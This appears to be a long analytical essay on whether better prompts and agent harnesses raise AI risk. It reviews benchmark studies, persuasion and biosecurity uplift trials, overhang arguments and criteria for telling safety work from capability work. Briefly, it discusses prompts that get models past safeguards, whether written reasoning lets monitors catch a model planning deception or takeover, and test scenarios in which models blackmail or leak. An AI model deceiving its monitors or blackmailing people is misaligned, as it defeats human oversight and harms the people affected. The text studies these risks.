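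Spending more does not explain the differences. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in the DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. Li and colleagues read through matched runs and found that models usually tried to repair their own errors, but success often depended on whether the harness reported the error in a usable form. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on their final command. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, which ended 48 runs where Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete editing command. Fixing most of these problems would require changing the program around the model rather than rewording the instructions.

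Zhang and colleagues go further, claiming that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. They cite SWE-bench Pro leaderboard results in which six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in a common harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They also cite an automatic search over a whole harness, including the prompt, that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

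Their claim is compatible with most of what Liu and Han found, because it covers only models of similar ability, and the differences between such models are already small. Some of the largest harness effects on record also come from comparing a good harness with a bad one. In one case that Liu and Han describe, a harness scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% once researchers had connected it fully. As with prompts, a wide gap between the best and worst harnesses is weak evidence of how much anyone would gain over a sensible default.

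### Harness gains across model generations

Two results from the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, reported in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggest that better models gain less from elaborate agent software. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness led the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the lead was 5.5 points. Switching to the newer model raised the score almost as much as switching to OpenHands, since Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.9% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 66.4% in OpenHands.

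In their own experiments, Hu and colleagues saw the same decline with Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points to 2.7. DeepSeek models showed no such smooth trend. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program to match the behaviour of an existing one. OpenCode consistently helped only the newest models on that benchmark, adding 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models on bug-fixing tasks in particular, so a harness would add less on those tasks. They ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the gains may differ in ordinary use.

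They then added harness components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each addition on ProgramBench. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Written guides that the agent could load when needed, the addition closest to a pure prompt, helped less than the best components. Automatically shortening the context cut costs sharply but lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details the agent still needed.

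The comparison between types of subagent comes closest to isolating the effect of instructions. A subagent is a separate run of the model with its own role, tools and empty history. Subagents with general roles, such as designing the architecture or repairing defects, lowered both models' scores. Subagents with roles chosen for ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Both kinds made many more tool calls than the basic agent, so extra activity alone cannot explain the gain. The choice of instructions seems to matter, although the successful ones were written for this kind of task and might not help much with others.

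### Techniques that a newer model replaced

If newer models need less help, the specialised systems that researchers built for older ones should lose their value. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, tested this on 35 papers from ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference, that each presented a system built around a language model. They replaced each system with one call to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, using a prompt that another model wrote from the paper. They gave Sonnet no tools, did not refine the prompt and allowed only one attempt at an answer.

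This simple replacement clearly beat 13 of the 35 tools (37%) and lost outright to another 13. Against the other nine, it won on some datasets or measures and lost on others. The headline range is 37% to 63%, but the upper figure is generous because it counts those nine mixed results as wins.

The comparison also favours the newer model because Salsabil and colleagues took the tools' scores from the original papers, where many of the tools ran on much weaker models, such as GPT-4o or models with 7 billion parameters. They did not rerun the tools with Sonnet 4.6, so a tool that lost the comparison might still improve that model's results. Some benchmarks were old enough to have appeared in Sonnet 4.6's training data. Because the budget was $15 per paper, they tested only part of the data for 20 of the papers.

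The single prompt beat all three tools that generated several candidate answers and picked one, and five of the nine that divided the reasoning into explicit stages. It did best on coding, beating six of nine tools. One tool that chose among candidate Java programs had solved 61.9% of its tasks, while the newer model solved 78.9% at the first attempt. These techniques helped older models with things they did badly, but which newer models do without help.

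Salsabil and colleagues also tried adding a description of each paper's method to the prompt, which should have helped if the value of a technique lay in its written procedure. The longer prompt did better for 12 papers, the shorter one did better for 14, and results were mixed for the other nine. The description was often useless to a model that could not carry out the procedure, for instance because one step required running a program.

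Most of the tools that the single prompt did not beat gave the model something it could not produce from the request alone. The prompt beat only one of the five tools that relied on specialised rules or procedures for their field, and only one of the eight that supplied extra facts about the project. One of these tools, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a separate code-analysis program to work out which parts of a program depend on others. It scored 90.8 out of 100, while the newer model on its own scored 43.1. Salsabil and colleagues think a newer model with tools of its own could close much of the remaining gap, but they have not tested one.

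## Whether getting more from existing models raises risk

Rewording a prompt now barely improves the strongest models' scores on tasks with exact answers, but tools, project information and well-chosen instructions still add several points on some longer tasks. Those gains are dangerous only if they come on top of progress that would have happened anyway (premise 3) and if more usable capability raises risk (premise 4).

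A better prompt could do harm by giving more people access to a dangerous ability. It could also speed up AI development, by attracting investment or by making AI more useful to the people who build it, and faster development leaves less time to prepare. A prompt can pose one of these risks without the other. If every large laboratory already uses a technique internally, posting it online won't speed up their research, but it may show a criminal a technique they didn't know.

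### Wider access to dangerous abilities

The misuse argument relies on prompts being cheap. A better prompt can make a model more expensive to run, but a tenfold increase matters much more to a company answering millions of questions a day than to someone who needs one dangerous answer. A government can keep track of the few organisations able to train a frontier model, but not of everyone able to write a prompt.

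Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", meaning protective measures that begin below the level of capability that looks hazardous. Suppose a developer considers a score of 60 on some test hazardous and thinks later enhancements could add 15 points. It would then introduce protections at 45. The gain from later enhancements is hard to estimate, however. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on chain-of-thought prompting appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and only then did people discover that a public model was much more capable than they had thought. He takes this as a sign that reliable evaluation before release may not be possible.

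Cheap prompts widen access only if prompting is what holds people back, and recent evidence from biology suggests that other obstacles matter more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With access to several leading models of mid-2025, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to three and a half.)

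Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with access to models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. The researchers conclude that users were not getting the best out of the models. But the models working alone had received only the question, with no solved examples, so a novice could have matched them by pasting in the question and copying out the answer. These users seem mostly to have lacked a sense of when to trust the model, which a better prompt would not have given them. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, however, people using models beat the best model alone, by 28% to 21%, though a few participants had found questions from that exam online. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks, so all these comparisons are rough.

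Physical laboratory work depends even less on how prompts are worded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory tasks with or without language models. Participants who used the models more did not perform better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model. People who were struggling may have asked for help more often, so the first result doesn't show that extra help is useless. But the results fit the explanation that manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

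The trial also suggests how a shared prompt could be dangerous. Novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask, or recognise an incomplete answer. An expert could write those questions, along with checks for incomplete answers, into a prompt and share it with people who could not have written it. Other prompts get a model past its safeguards, which gives more people access to abilities the model already has.

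### The same strategy on four persuasive models

Political persuasion offers a more direct test, because researchers have tried one prompting strategy on several leading models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Chatbots tried to change people's minds about raising the US minimum wage and about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A "plain" prompt only asked the model to persuade, while an "information" prompt told it to do so by giving information. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the information strategy had done best of eight, beating a plain prompt by 2.26 percentage points.

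The table shows results from the second experiment, in November 2025. Each figure is the shift towards the chatbot's side, in percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In the second experiment, the information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect, while Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive. The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rises. In the first experiment, three months earlier, the same strategy lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points but raised the effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 by less than one point each. Each figure in the second experiment has a standard error of about 2 to 5 points, so the gains of about 3 points for Claude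 and Grok could be chance. Across all the models, the information prompt showed no advantage in either experiment.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the use of ten strategies. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged some action, such as signing a petition, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers, which the information prompt encourages, made no measurable difference. The study didn't assign these strategies at random, though, so a chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person already seemed convinced.

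The result weakens the link between better prompts and this particular risk. On immigration, the chatbots in the first experiment moved opinion by 20 points on average, against 13.5 for a human campaign video, and the plain prompt did at least as well as the informed one. Anyone who simply asked had access to the ability. A propagandist who copied the best strategy from the earlier study and used it with GPT-5 would have lost almost half the effect. (The surveys measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they don't show how long any of this lasts.)

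The prompt's effect on results also makes it harder to test models for danger. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. An evaluator who had used only the information prompt would have ranked the models wrongly and badly underestimated how persuasive GPT-5 can be.

### Investment and faster research

Faster AI development could harm people even if nobody misuses a prompt. Better prompts could speed up development by attracting investment, but a single prompt is unlikely to attract much. In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that people who wanted to scale up AI were already pushing hard enough to run into shortages of chips, money and trained researchers, so further enthusiasm would have less and less effect. He also noted that AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop towards a goal, became popular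 before it worked in practice. If so, people did not need good prompts to become excited about agents.

Making AI more useful in AI research could be more serious. In the simple growth model, where capability C grows as dC/dt = kC, a one-off improvement brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. A technique that speeds up research raises k instead, so the time saved keeps growing for as long as the advantage lasts.

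Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI does a quarter of the work of developing new models and that a better prompt makes this quarter 10% faster. The time needed for any given amount of progress falls to

0.75 + 0.25 / 1.1 ≈ 0.977

of what it was, so research goes about 2.3% faster. If a new model makes the prompt obsolete after six months, the field will have gained about four days. If the technique becomes a lasting part of how models work, a milestone ten years away arrives almost three months early. Both figures assume that the whole field adopts the prompt and that nobody else would have found it. If the laboratories would have found it a week later, publishing it gains about four hours.

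Losing a few hours or days of preparation time would make no difference to a treaty or a research programme, but losing several months might. The risk from lost time therefore depends mainly on whether a technique lasts and how long others would have needed to find it.

### What others would have found anyway

Critics of prompt work cite chain-of-thought prompting more than any other example. The essayist Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates its discovery to July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. Players of AI Dungeon and early OpenAI customers noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple arithmetic but could often do it inside a fictional dialogue where a character worked through the problem step by step. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and several academic teams later rediscovered the method, sometimes under other names such as "scratchpad". According to Christiano, people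 inside OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3.

In the discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one contributor wrote that coming up with the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had almost given up several times. Others persisted because the effect was so large. Gwern attributes the size of the effect to the way errors multiply. If a model gets each step right with probability P, it solves a problem of n steps with probability Pⁿ. For a five-step problem, increasing P from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%.

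Many people found the technique within a short time, so no single discoverer can have brought its discovery forward by much. But another 18 months passed before the January 2022 paper made it widely known, and the first reasoning models appeared only in 2024. Someone who had publicised the technique in 2020 might have shortened that delay.

Lack of publicity probably doesn't explain all of the technique's slow spread. Christiano attributes it to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. Gwern adds that the technique seemed to emerge only in very large models, and Davidson and colleagues note that enhancements often start to work only once a model is large enough. A famous blog post in 2020 would not have produced larger models. The history is therefore good evidence that the technique would have been discovered anyway, but much weaker evidence about the effect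 of publicizing it.

Chain-of-thought prompting may also be a misleading precedent, because its effect was large and many people tend to discover large effects. A prompt that adds one or two points to a leading model's score is easier to overlook, so an outsider could be the only person to find it, though it would also offer less benefit.

Commenters on Christiano's argument thought the main consideration should be whether the work would have happened anyway. One gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that its maker had told to destroy humanity. Trying out such an agent in a controlled setting seemed clearly good to this commenter if people were about to build it anyway, but building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried seemed a bad idea. The commenter admitted that it is often hard to know in advance which of these one is doing. There is also a risk, the commenter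 warned, that each of a few laboratories builds something because it expects the others to, so that their belief that it would be built anyway is true only because they all hold it. This problem applies more to expensive projects than to prompts, which thousands of people can stumble on independently.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, writing and office work, so an outsider's general prompt for these tasks probably adds very little. They have no such reason to make a model better at a narrow, dangerous task. If the model's weights are public, the developer also can't withdraw it or add protections after someone finds a prompt that does this. A specialised prompt for a dangerous task on an open model is therefore the most likely to produce a harmful gain that developers wouldn't have found themselves.

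### How much ability is still untapped

Alfour argues that evaluators either miss abilities or help to advance them. He writes that most of GPT-3's now-known capabilities were still unknown when OpenAI released it, and that companies have since put far more effort into building the next model than into understanding the last one. He argues that this creates a growing overhang of undiscovered abilities, which safety policies don't account for. Many such policies rely on "red lines", levels of capability at which a developer should stop or add protections, but a model might be far past a line by the time a test shows that it has reached it. Even if development paused, people could keep finding new abilities in existing models.

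Alfour accepts that research on the overhang is capability work, because techniques that improve weak models would probably improve strong ones too. This makes his position somewhat awkward, because the size of the overhang is what society most needs to know, and he thinks studying it is dangerous.

Commenters disputed the size of the gap in several replies. One, writing after the release of GPT-5, guessed that it had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. By then, reinforcement learning had brought out much of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. Another commenter noted that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its pre-training. The first commenter thought one could put a rough upper limit on the remaining gap on messier tasks by assuming that better elicitation would make a model as good at them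 as it already is at the trained ones. Using huge amounts of compute on each answer might produce results six to twelve months earlier, but it would be too expensive to be practical.

Others pointed to the limited gains from agent software. Claude 4 Opus scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line and 74% in a fuller setup. According to one reply, METR worked hard on its own agents and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the companies' next round of training. The other side was asked for useful tasks that current models could do but were failing for lack of elicitation. They listed methods, such as better prompts and fine-tuning, and argued that in three years people will again know much more about using today's models.

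That argument relies on GPT-3 being typical. Hobbyists could find large gains in 2020 because the model had barely any training beyond predicting text, and almost nobody had looked for them. Developers now train models on the behaviour that hobbyists had to use prompts to get. The weak results from prompt optimisers on strong models fit the replies better than Alfour's claim that an hour of learning prompt engineering still brings "massive returns". An hour may well help an individual who prompts badly, though.

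Another commenter suggested testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if given the best possible elicitation. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, a better harness was worth roughly one model update to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference is enough to mislead an evaluator, but it is far from a large hidden jump in capability.

The replies are less reassuring about dangerous abilities. The proposed limit on messy tasks is based on tasks that developers train for, and they don't usually train models to be good at making weapons. The commenter who proposed it thought a fair amount of effort could plausibly get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models, which would make open models more dangerous than they seem. Another commenter objected that the limit gives little assurance anyway, because elicitation methods will probably start to fail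 on sufficiently advanced systems, perhaps gradually and without anyone noticing.

### Closing the gap early

In 2023, Christiano started from the same concern about overhangs but took a more favourable view of closing them. Companies were then spending billions on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents (programs that run a model through many prompts and tools), and agents mattered a great deal, a small later investment could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Finding the easy improvements early would leave fewer to find when models were more dangerous.

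Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now. This costs one day of preparation, which we can count as 1. If the same work slows later progress by r days, and each of those days is worth v times as much as a day now, the net value is

rv − 1.

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5. He guessed that v was about 2 for technical safety work, because researchers will be able to study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. With these guesses, the result is exactly zero. The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs.

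| Days returned later (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If nothing comes back later (r = 0), the work does harm no matter how valuable later time is. If r is 0.9 and v is 2, the good it does is almost as large as the harm at r = 0. In general, the trade is worthwhile only if v is greater than 1/r.

Both inputs, r and v, are guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of r from 0 to 0.9, a range that runs from clear harm to clear benefit. Nobody can measure r directly, because that would require knowing how fast later progress would have been without the earlier work. He thought v might be well above 2 for policy, since governments seem to respond to what AI can visibly do.

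The value of r can also be negative. Christiano pointed out that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. He expected r to be positive in neglected areas, where investment has room to grow, and well below zero for improvements in chips. A commenter objected that practice with agents would teach people to build better ones around later, stronger models, which would also lower r. At r = −0.5 and v = 2, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of two days.

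Powerful AI can arrive sooner even when the result is favourable. With r at 0.5, it arrives half a day sooner for each day of acceleration, and the calculation breaks even only because the remaining time is more valuable. Someone whose preparations need a fixed number of months, such as building the technology to verify a treaty, might reasonably prefer to have more time. Another commenter noticed that the argument also assumes the next jump in capability won't be catastrophic, since otherwise there would be no later time to benefit from.

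The case for a high r has weakened since 2023 because it depended on agents and prompts being neglected. Companies now sell coding agents as major products and train their models to run in them. General work on agents and prompts is therefore less likely to use up improvements that would otherwise have arrived in a rush, although neglected uses may remain. Christiano was unsure about the net effect of better agents and leaned slightly towards thinking it good, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up for safety's sake, partly because capability researchers would find the improvements anyway. People who reject premise 3 also think the improvements would be found anyway. If that's true, the work neither loses time now nor gains any later.

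### Readable steps and trained-in ability

Christiano was also relaxed about agents because they might be a safer kind of AI. An agent built from prompts breaks a task into steps that people can understand, and a person or another model can check each one. The model inside can be weaker than a model that has the same overall ability on its own, which makes it less likely to have learned to behave well in training while pursuing other aims. Others have argued that a plan to deceive people and take control would need a long series of steps, and that a network can complete only a limited number before it has to write something down, so some of the plan ought to appear in the text.

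Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that developers would not build agents this way for long. He said that splitting tasks into parts had barely improved on good prompts, and that AutoGPT did not really work. He expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding them for results on complicated tasks, which would move the planning inside the model. He thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to check what it was doing. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He was willing to bet that the gaps between a model's instant answers, its answers with chain-of-thought reasoning and its answers with tools would keep widening.

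Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of the gain in reasoning models came from the training and half from longer reasoning, so the training was not marginal. Recent comparisons of harnesses also found no clear benefit from lengthy standing instructions or subagents with general roles. Much of the skill of breaking down a task now seems to be in the model itself. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics "in one shot".

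Christiano was right that written reasoning would remain important. End-to-end training mostly taught models to write out their steps at greater length, and the other half of Epoch AI's estimated gain came from letting them do so. One commenter on the exchange cited research in which models were unreliable at combining even two facts without writing out their steps, and larger models were only slightly better. So models still work through difficult problems in text that people can read.

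The text a model writes may not show how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers removed half of the reasoning that models had written for mathematics questions, and performance barely fell. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that the written steps "may not be linked to the final output". A model may simply write more steps than it needs, which would not mean that its actual reasoning is hidden. But the result is a reason not to assume that reading the steps reveals the reasoning.

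Tools and notes make a model's thinking even harder to inspect. In a discussion with Christiano in December 2022, Alfour argued that a model that can store notes outside itself might come to represent its knowledge in ways that methods for inspecting its weights would miss. The two agreed in principle that even with just a pencil and paper, a model can do kinds of thinking that don't take place within the model alone. Keeping ability outside the weights therefore helps only if someone reads the whole record, including the notes.

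Christiano's claim also doesn't directly apply to ordinary work on prompts, because he compared two systems of equal ability, one relying more on readable steps and the other on a larger model. A better prompt for an existing model makes the whole system more capable while the model stays the same size. That is safer only if developers respond by training a smaller model than they otherwise would have. OpenAI apparently trained a smaller model for GPT-5, but it made up the difference with post-training, which puts ability into the weights.

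A prompting technique that people can read may later be trained into a model's weights. According to Gwern, training on step-by-step text had become standard by 2023, only a year after the technique became widely known, and had already produced large gains in capability.

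## How the line between safety work and capability work is drawn

Weighing the safety benefits of prompt work against the capability it adds, as in Premise 5, requires telling the two apart. This is difficult because one prompt can provide both. For example, asking a model to write out its steps made its reasoning easier to check and also led to reasoning models. People who work on AI risk have used at least four criteria to distinguish safety work from capability work: the researcher's purpose, the effect on general capabilities, the order in which technologies arrive, and whether capability researchers would do the work anyway.

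### The researcher's purpose

The simplest criterion is the researcher's intent, so a prompt would count as safety work if its author wrote it to find or prevent dangerous behaviour. Few people defend this criterion in print, but many seem to apply it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain of "safety by association", in which research from safety teams or famous safety researchers counts as safety research by default. They say some of it would look like ordinary capability research if it were framed differently and had different authors.

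A prompt has the same effect whoever wrote it, which is the obvious objection to drawing the line by purpose. Purpose does help predict what people will do next. An evaluator who finds a prompt that makes a model better at hacking has a reason to keep it private, while someone selling a hacking tool does not. But then what matters is whether the prompt stays private, and others can check that without knowing anyone's motives.

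### The effect on general capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) draws the line by results. Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety test. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capabilities, meaning its accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. Model C is better than A at both. The increase in C's general capabilities is a capability externality. A more capable model can avoid accidents more easily but can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so C's overall improvement in safety is less certain than B's.

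Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and more cautious researchers to avoid advancing capabilities at all. They use truthfulness to show how a research goal can be narrowed. A model can become more truthful by being more accurate, more honest or better calibrated (for example, correct on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence). Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend that safety researchers work on honesty and calibration.

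One objection is that safety work without any capability benefit may go unused. For example, training an image classifier on deliberately misleading images makes it harder to fool, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy and costs more, so most real-world classifiers are trained without it. A prompt that makes an agent both safer and more useful is far more likely to end up in a product.

A more serious problem for prompts is that a general score can miss a narrow danger. A prompt that helps a model write malicious software and changes nothing else has no effect on general capabilities, but it is the kind of prompt that worries people who accept premise 4.

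### The order in which technologies arrive

The forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept* credits the third criterion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in *Superintelligence*. It usually means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns this into advice for governments and other funders. Some technologies reduce the risks of others, and some are safer substitutes, as low-emission technologies are for more polluting ones. Funders can use these relationships by changing which technology arrives first.

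Work that adds to capabilities can still meet this criterion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous ability will arrive in 24 months and a defence against it in 30, leaving six months without protection. If a piece of research brings the ability forward to month 23 and the defence to month 26, the unprotected period shrinks to three months. A researcher who avoids all capability externalities would reject this work, while someone concerned with the order of arrival would welcome it.

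The strongest objection is that a defence often depends on the technology it defends against. Limits on AI agents, for example, are hard to test well before agents exist. Slowing the development of agents may look wise before they exist, but once they exist it can also delay the defences. Applying the criterion therefore requires forecasting at least two dates and judging how one depends on the other. For prompts, much of the dangerous technology is already in use. Sandbrink and his co-authors think the approach can still help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

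### Whether someone else would do the work

The fourth criterion turns premise 3 into a test of what to work on by discounting anything that capability researchers would soon have found themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply a version of this test when they argue that safety researchers needn't advance capabilities to study later problems, since the rest of the field will advance them.

Their paper includes a checklist for assessing safety research, which they fill in for their own earlier project on moral behaviour in text adventure games. To run the experiments, they had modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2 would generate text faster. They acknowledge that this contributes to general capabilities research, but leave the box for capability work unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups.

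The argument that someone else would soon have done the same work is reasonable for a small software change, but nearly anyone working in a busy field could use it as an excuse. It also removes credit along with blame, since a safety researcher who writes a calibration prompt today has achieved little if a company would have written the same one next week. This criterion measures how much difference the work makes, but not whether the difference is to safety or to capabilities.

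### Correlating safety benchmarks with capabilities

Ren and colleagues wanted to decide what counts as safety by measurement instead of argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the co-authors, so the paper partly develops their own criterion. It asks whether models with better general capabilities also do better on each safety benchmark. If they do, a company can train a larger model, report the higher score and present it as progress on safety, a practice the paper's title calls "safetywashing".

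The calculation works as follows.

1. Collect scores for many models on a set of capability benchmarks. The main analysis covered 26 open chat models and 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so that 0 means an average result for this group of models.
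3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks that differs most between models. This is the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, it behaves much like an overall average.
4. Use the weights to give each model a single capabilities score.
5. Rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then measure how closely the two rankings agree.

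If zᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the benchmark's weight, then

capabilities scoreᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability results. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model lowest at −7.56.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, then, when no two models tie,

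ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models differ by one place between the rankings, so the sum of the squared differences (Σd²) is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed ones give −100%. Because ρ depends only on order, it is the same whether the safety scores range from 50 to 51 or from 10 to 90. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply a safety score rises with capabilities, since a company gains little from advertising a tiny increase.

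The table gives their main results for language models. They had adjusted the scores so that higher always means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capabilities (%) |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench 79, Chatbot Arena 62 |
| Knowing moral norms | ETHICS 82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 81 |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY 89, GPQA 78 |
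| Coping with text chosen or altered to mislead models | ANLI 82, AdvGLUE 66, AdvGLUE++ 46 |
| Calibration (correlated with accuracy on the same questions) | Brier score 96, RMS calibration error 20 |
| Avoiding bias | Discrim-Eval 33, CrowS-Pairs 29, BBQ with ambiguous questions −37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack, −28 to −43 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI −50 |
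| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy −67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP −81 to −88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, and they conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow general capabilities. Counting WMDP once, the table has ten results above 40% and ten below.

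The finding of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA and QuALITY are ordinary tests of science and reading that some researchers use in experiments on supervision. Without them, the count is eight out of 18. The correlations also vary with the models and tests used. For one kind of jailbreak, the correlation was −31% among chat models and −79% among base models, which have had no training to refuse requests. For RMS calibration error, it was a low 20% on MMLU but 48% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

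Successful safety research can also produce a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to find techniques that make safety improve automatically as developers train larger models. If someone found such a technique and every developer adopted it, scores on the benchmark would start to rise closely with capabilities. The benchmark would then be a poor target for further safety research, but the work that found the technique would still have been safety research.

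### Results for later models

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the full analysis on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and used MMLU and GPQA to measure general knowledge.

Their results suggest that some correlations depend heavily on how a benchmark is scored. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. When accuracy was averaged over the two kinds of record, its correlation with MMLU scores was 71%. For the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe, the correlation was only 16% across 20 models. It had been 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested nine models, so studies of a few models can be badly misleading.

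The other benchmarks look more independent of capability. The scores that Wang and colleagues list for 18 models give a correlation with GPQA of roughly 12% for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and 29% for InjecAgent, which tests whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −44%).

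*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and how rarely they choose to misuse dangerous abilities. It measures general capability with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), one of two rankings that Ren and colleagues had treated as tests of alignment before concluding that both mostly measure capabilities.

Safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capabilities don't necessarily measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the benchmarks that had shown little correlation with capabilities and found that many of them, with the exception of the jailbreak tests, were barely related to each other either. A prompt that improves one of these scores may therefore not improve the others.

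### Why a correlation does not settle the matter for a prompt

All these correlations compare different models, while a prompt changes the behaviour of a single model. Among schoolchildren, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children tend to be taller and know more words, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, a prompt could improve a model's score on a safety benchmark without making the model more capable, even if models that score well on that benchmark may tend to be more capable.

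Calibration is a good example. The Brier score penalises a model for the gap between its stated confidence and the actual result. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence c and is right with probability a, the average penalty is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure. Its penalty is about 0.27, of which 0.0625 is calibration error and 0.21 depends only on accuracy. If a new prompt leads it to claim 75% instead, the penalty falls to about 0.21 because calibration improves, while accuracy stays the same.

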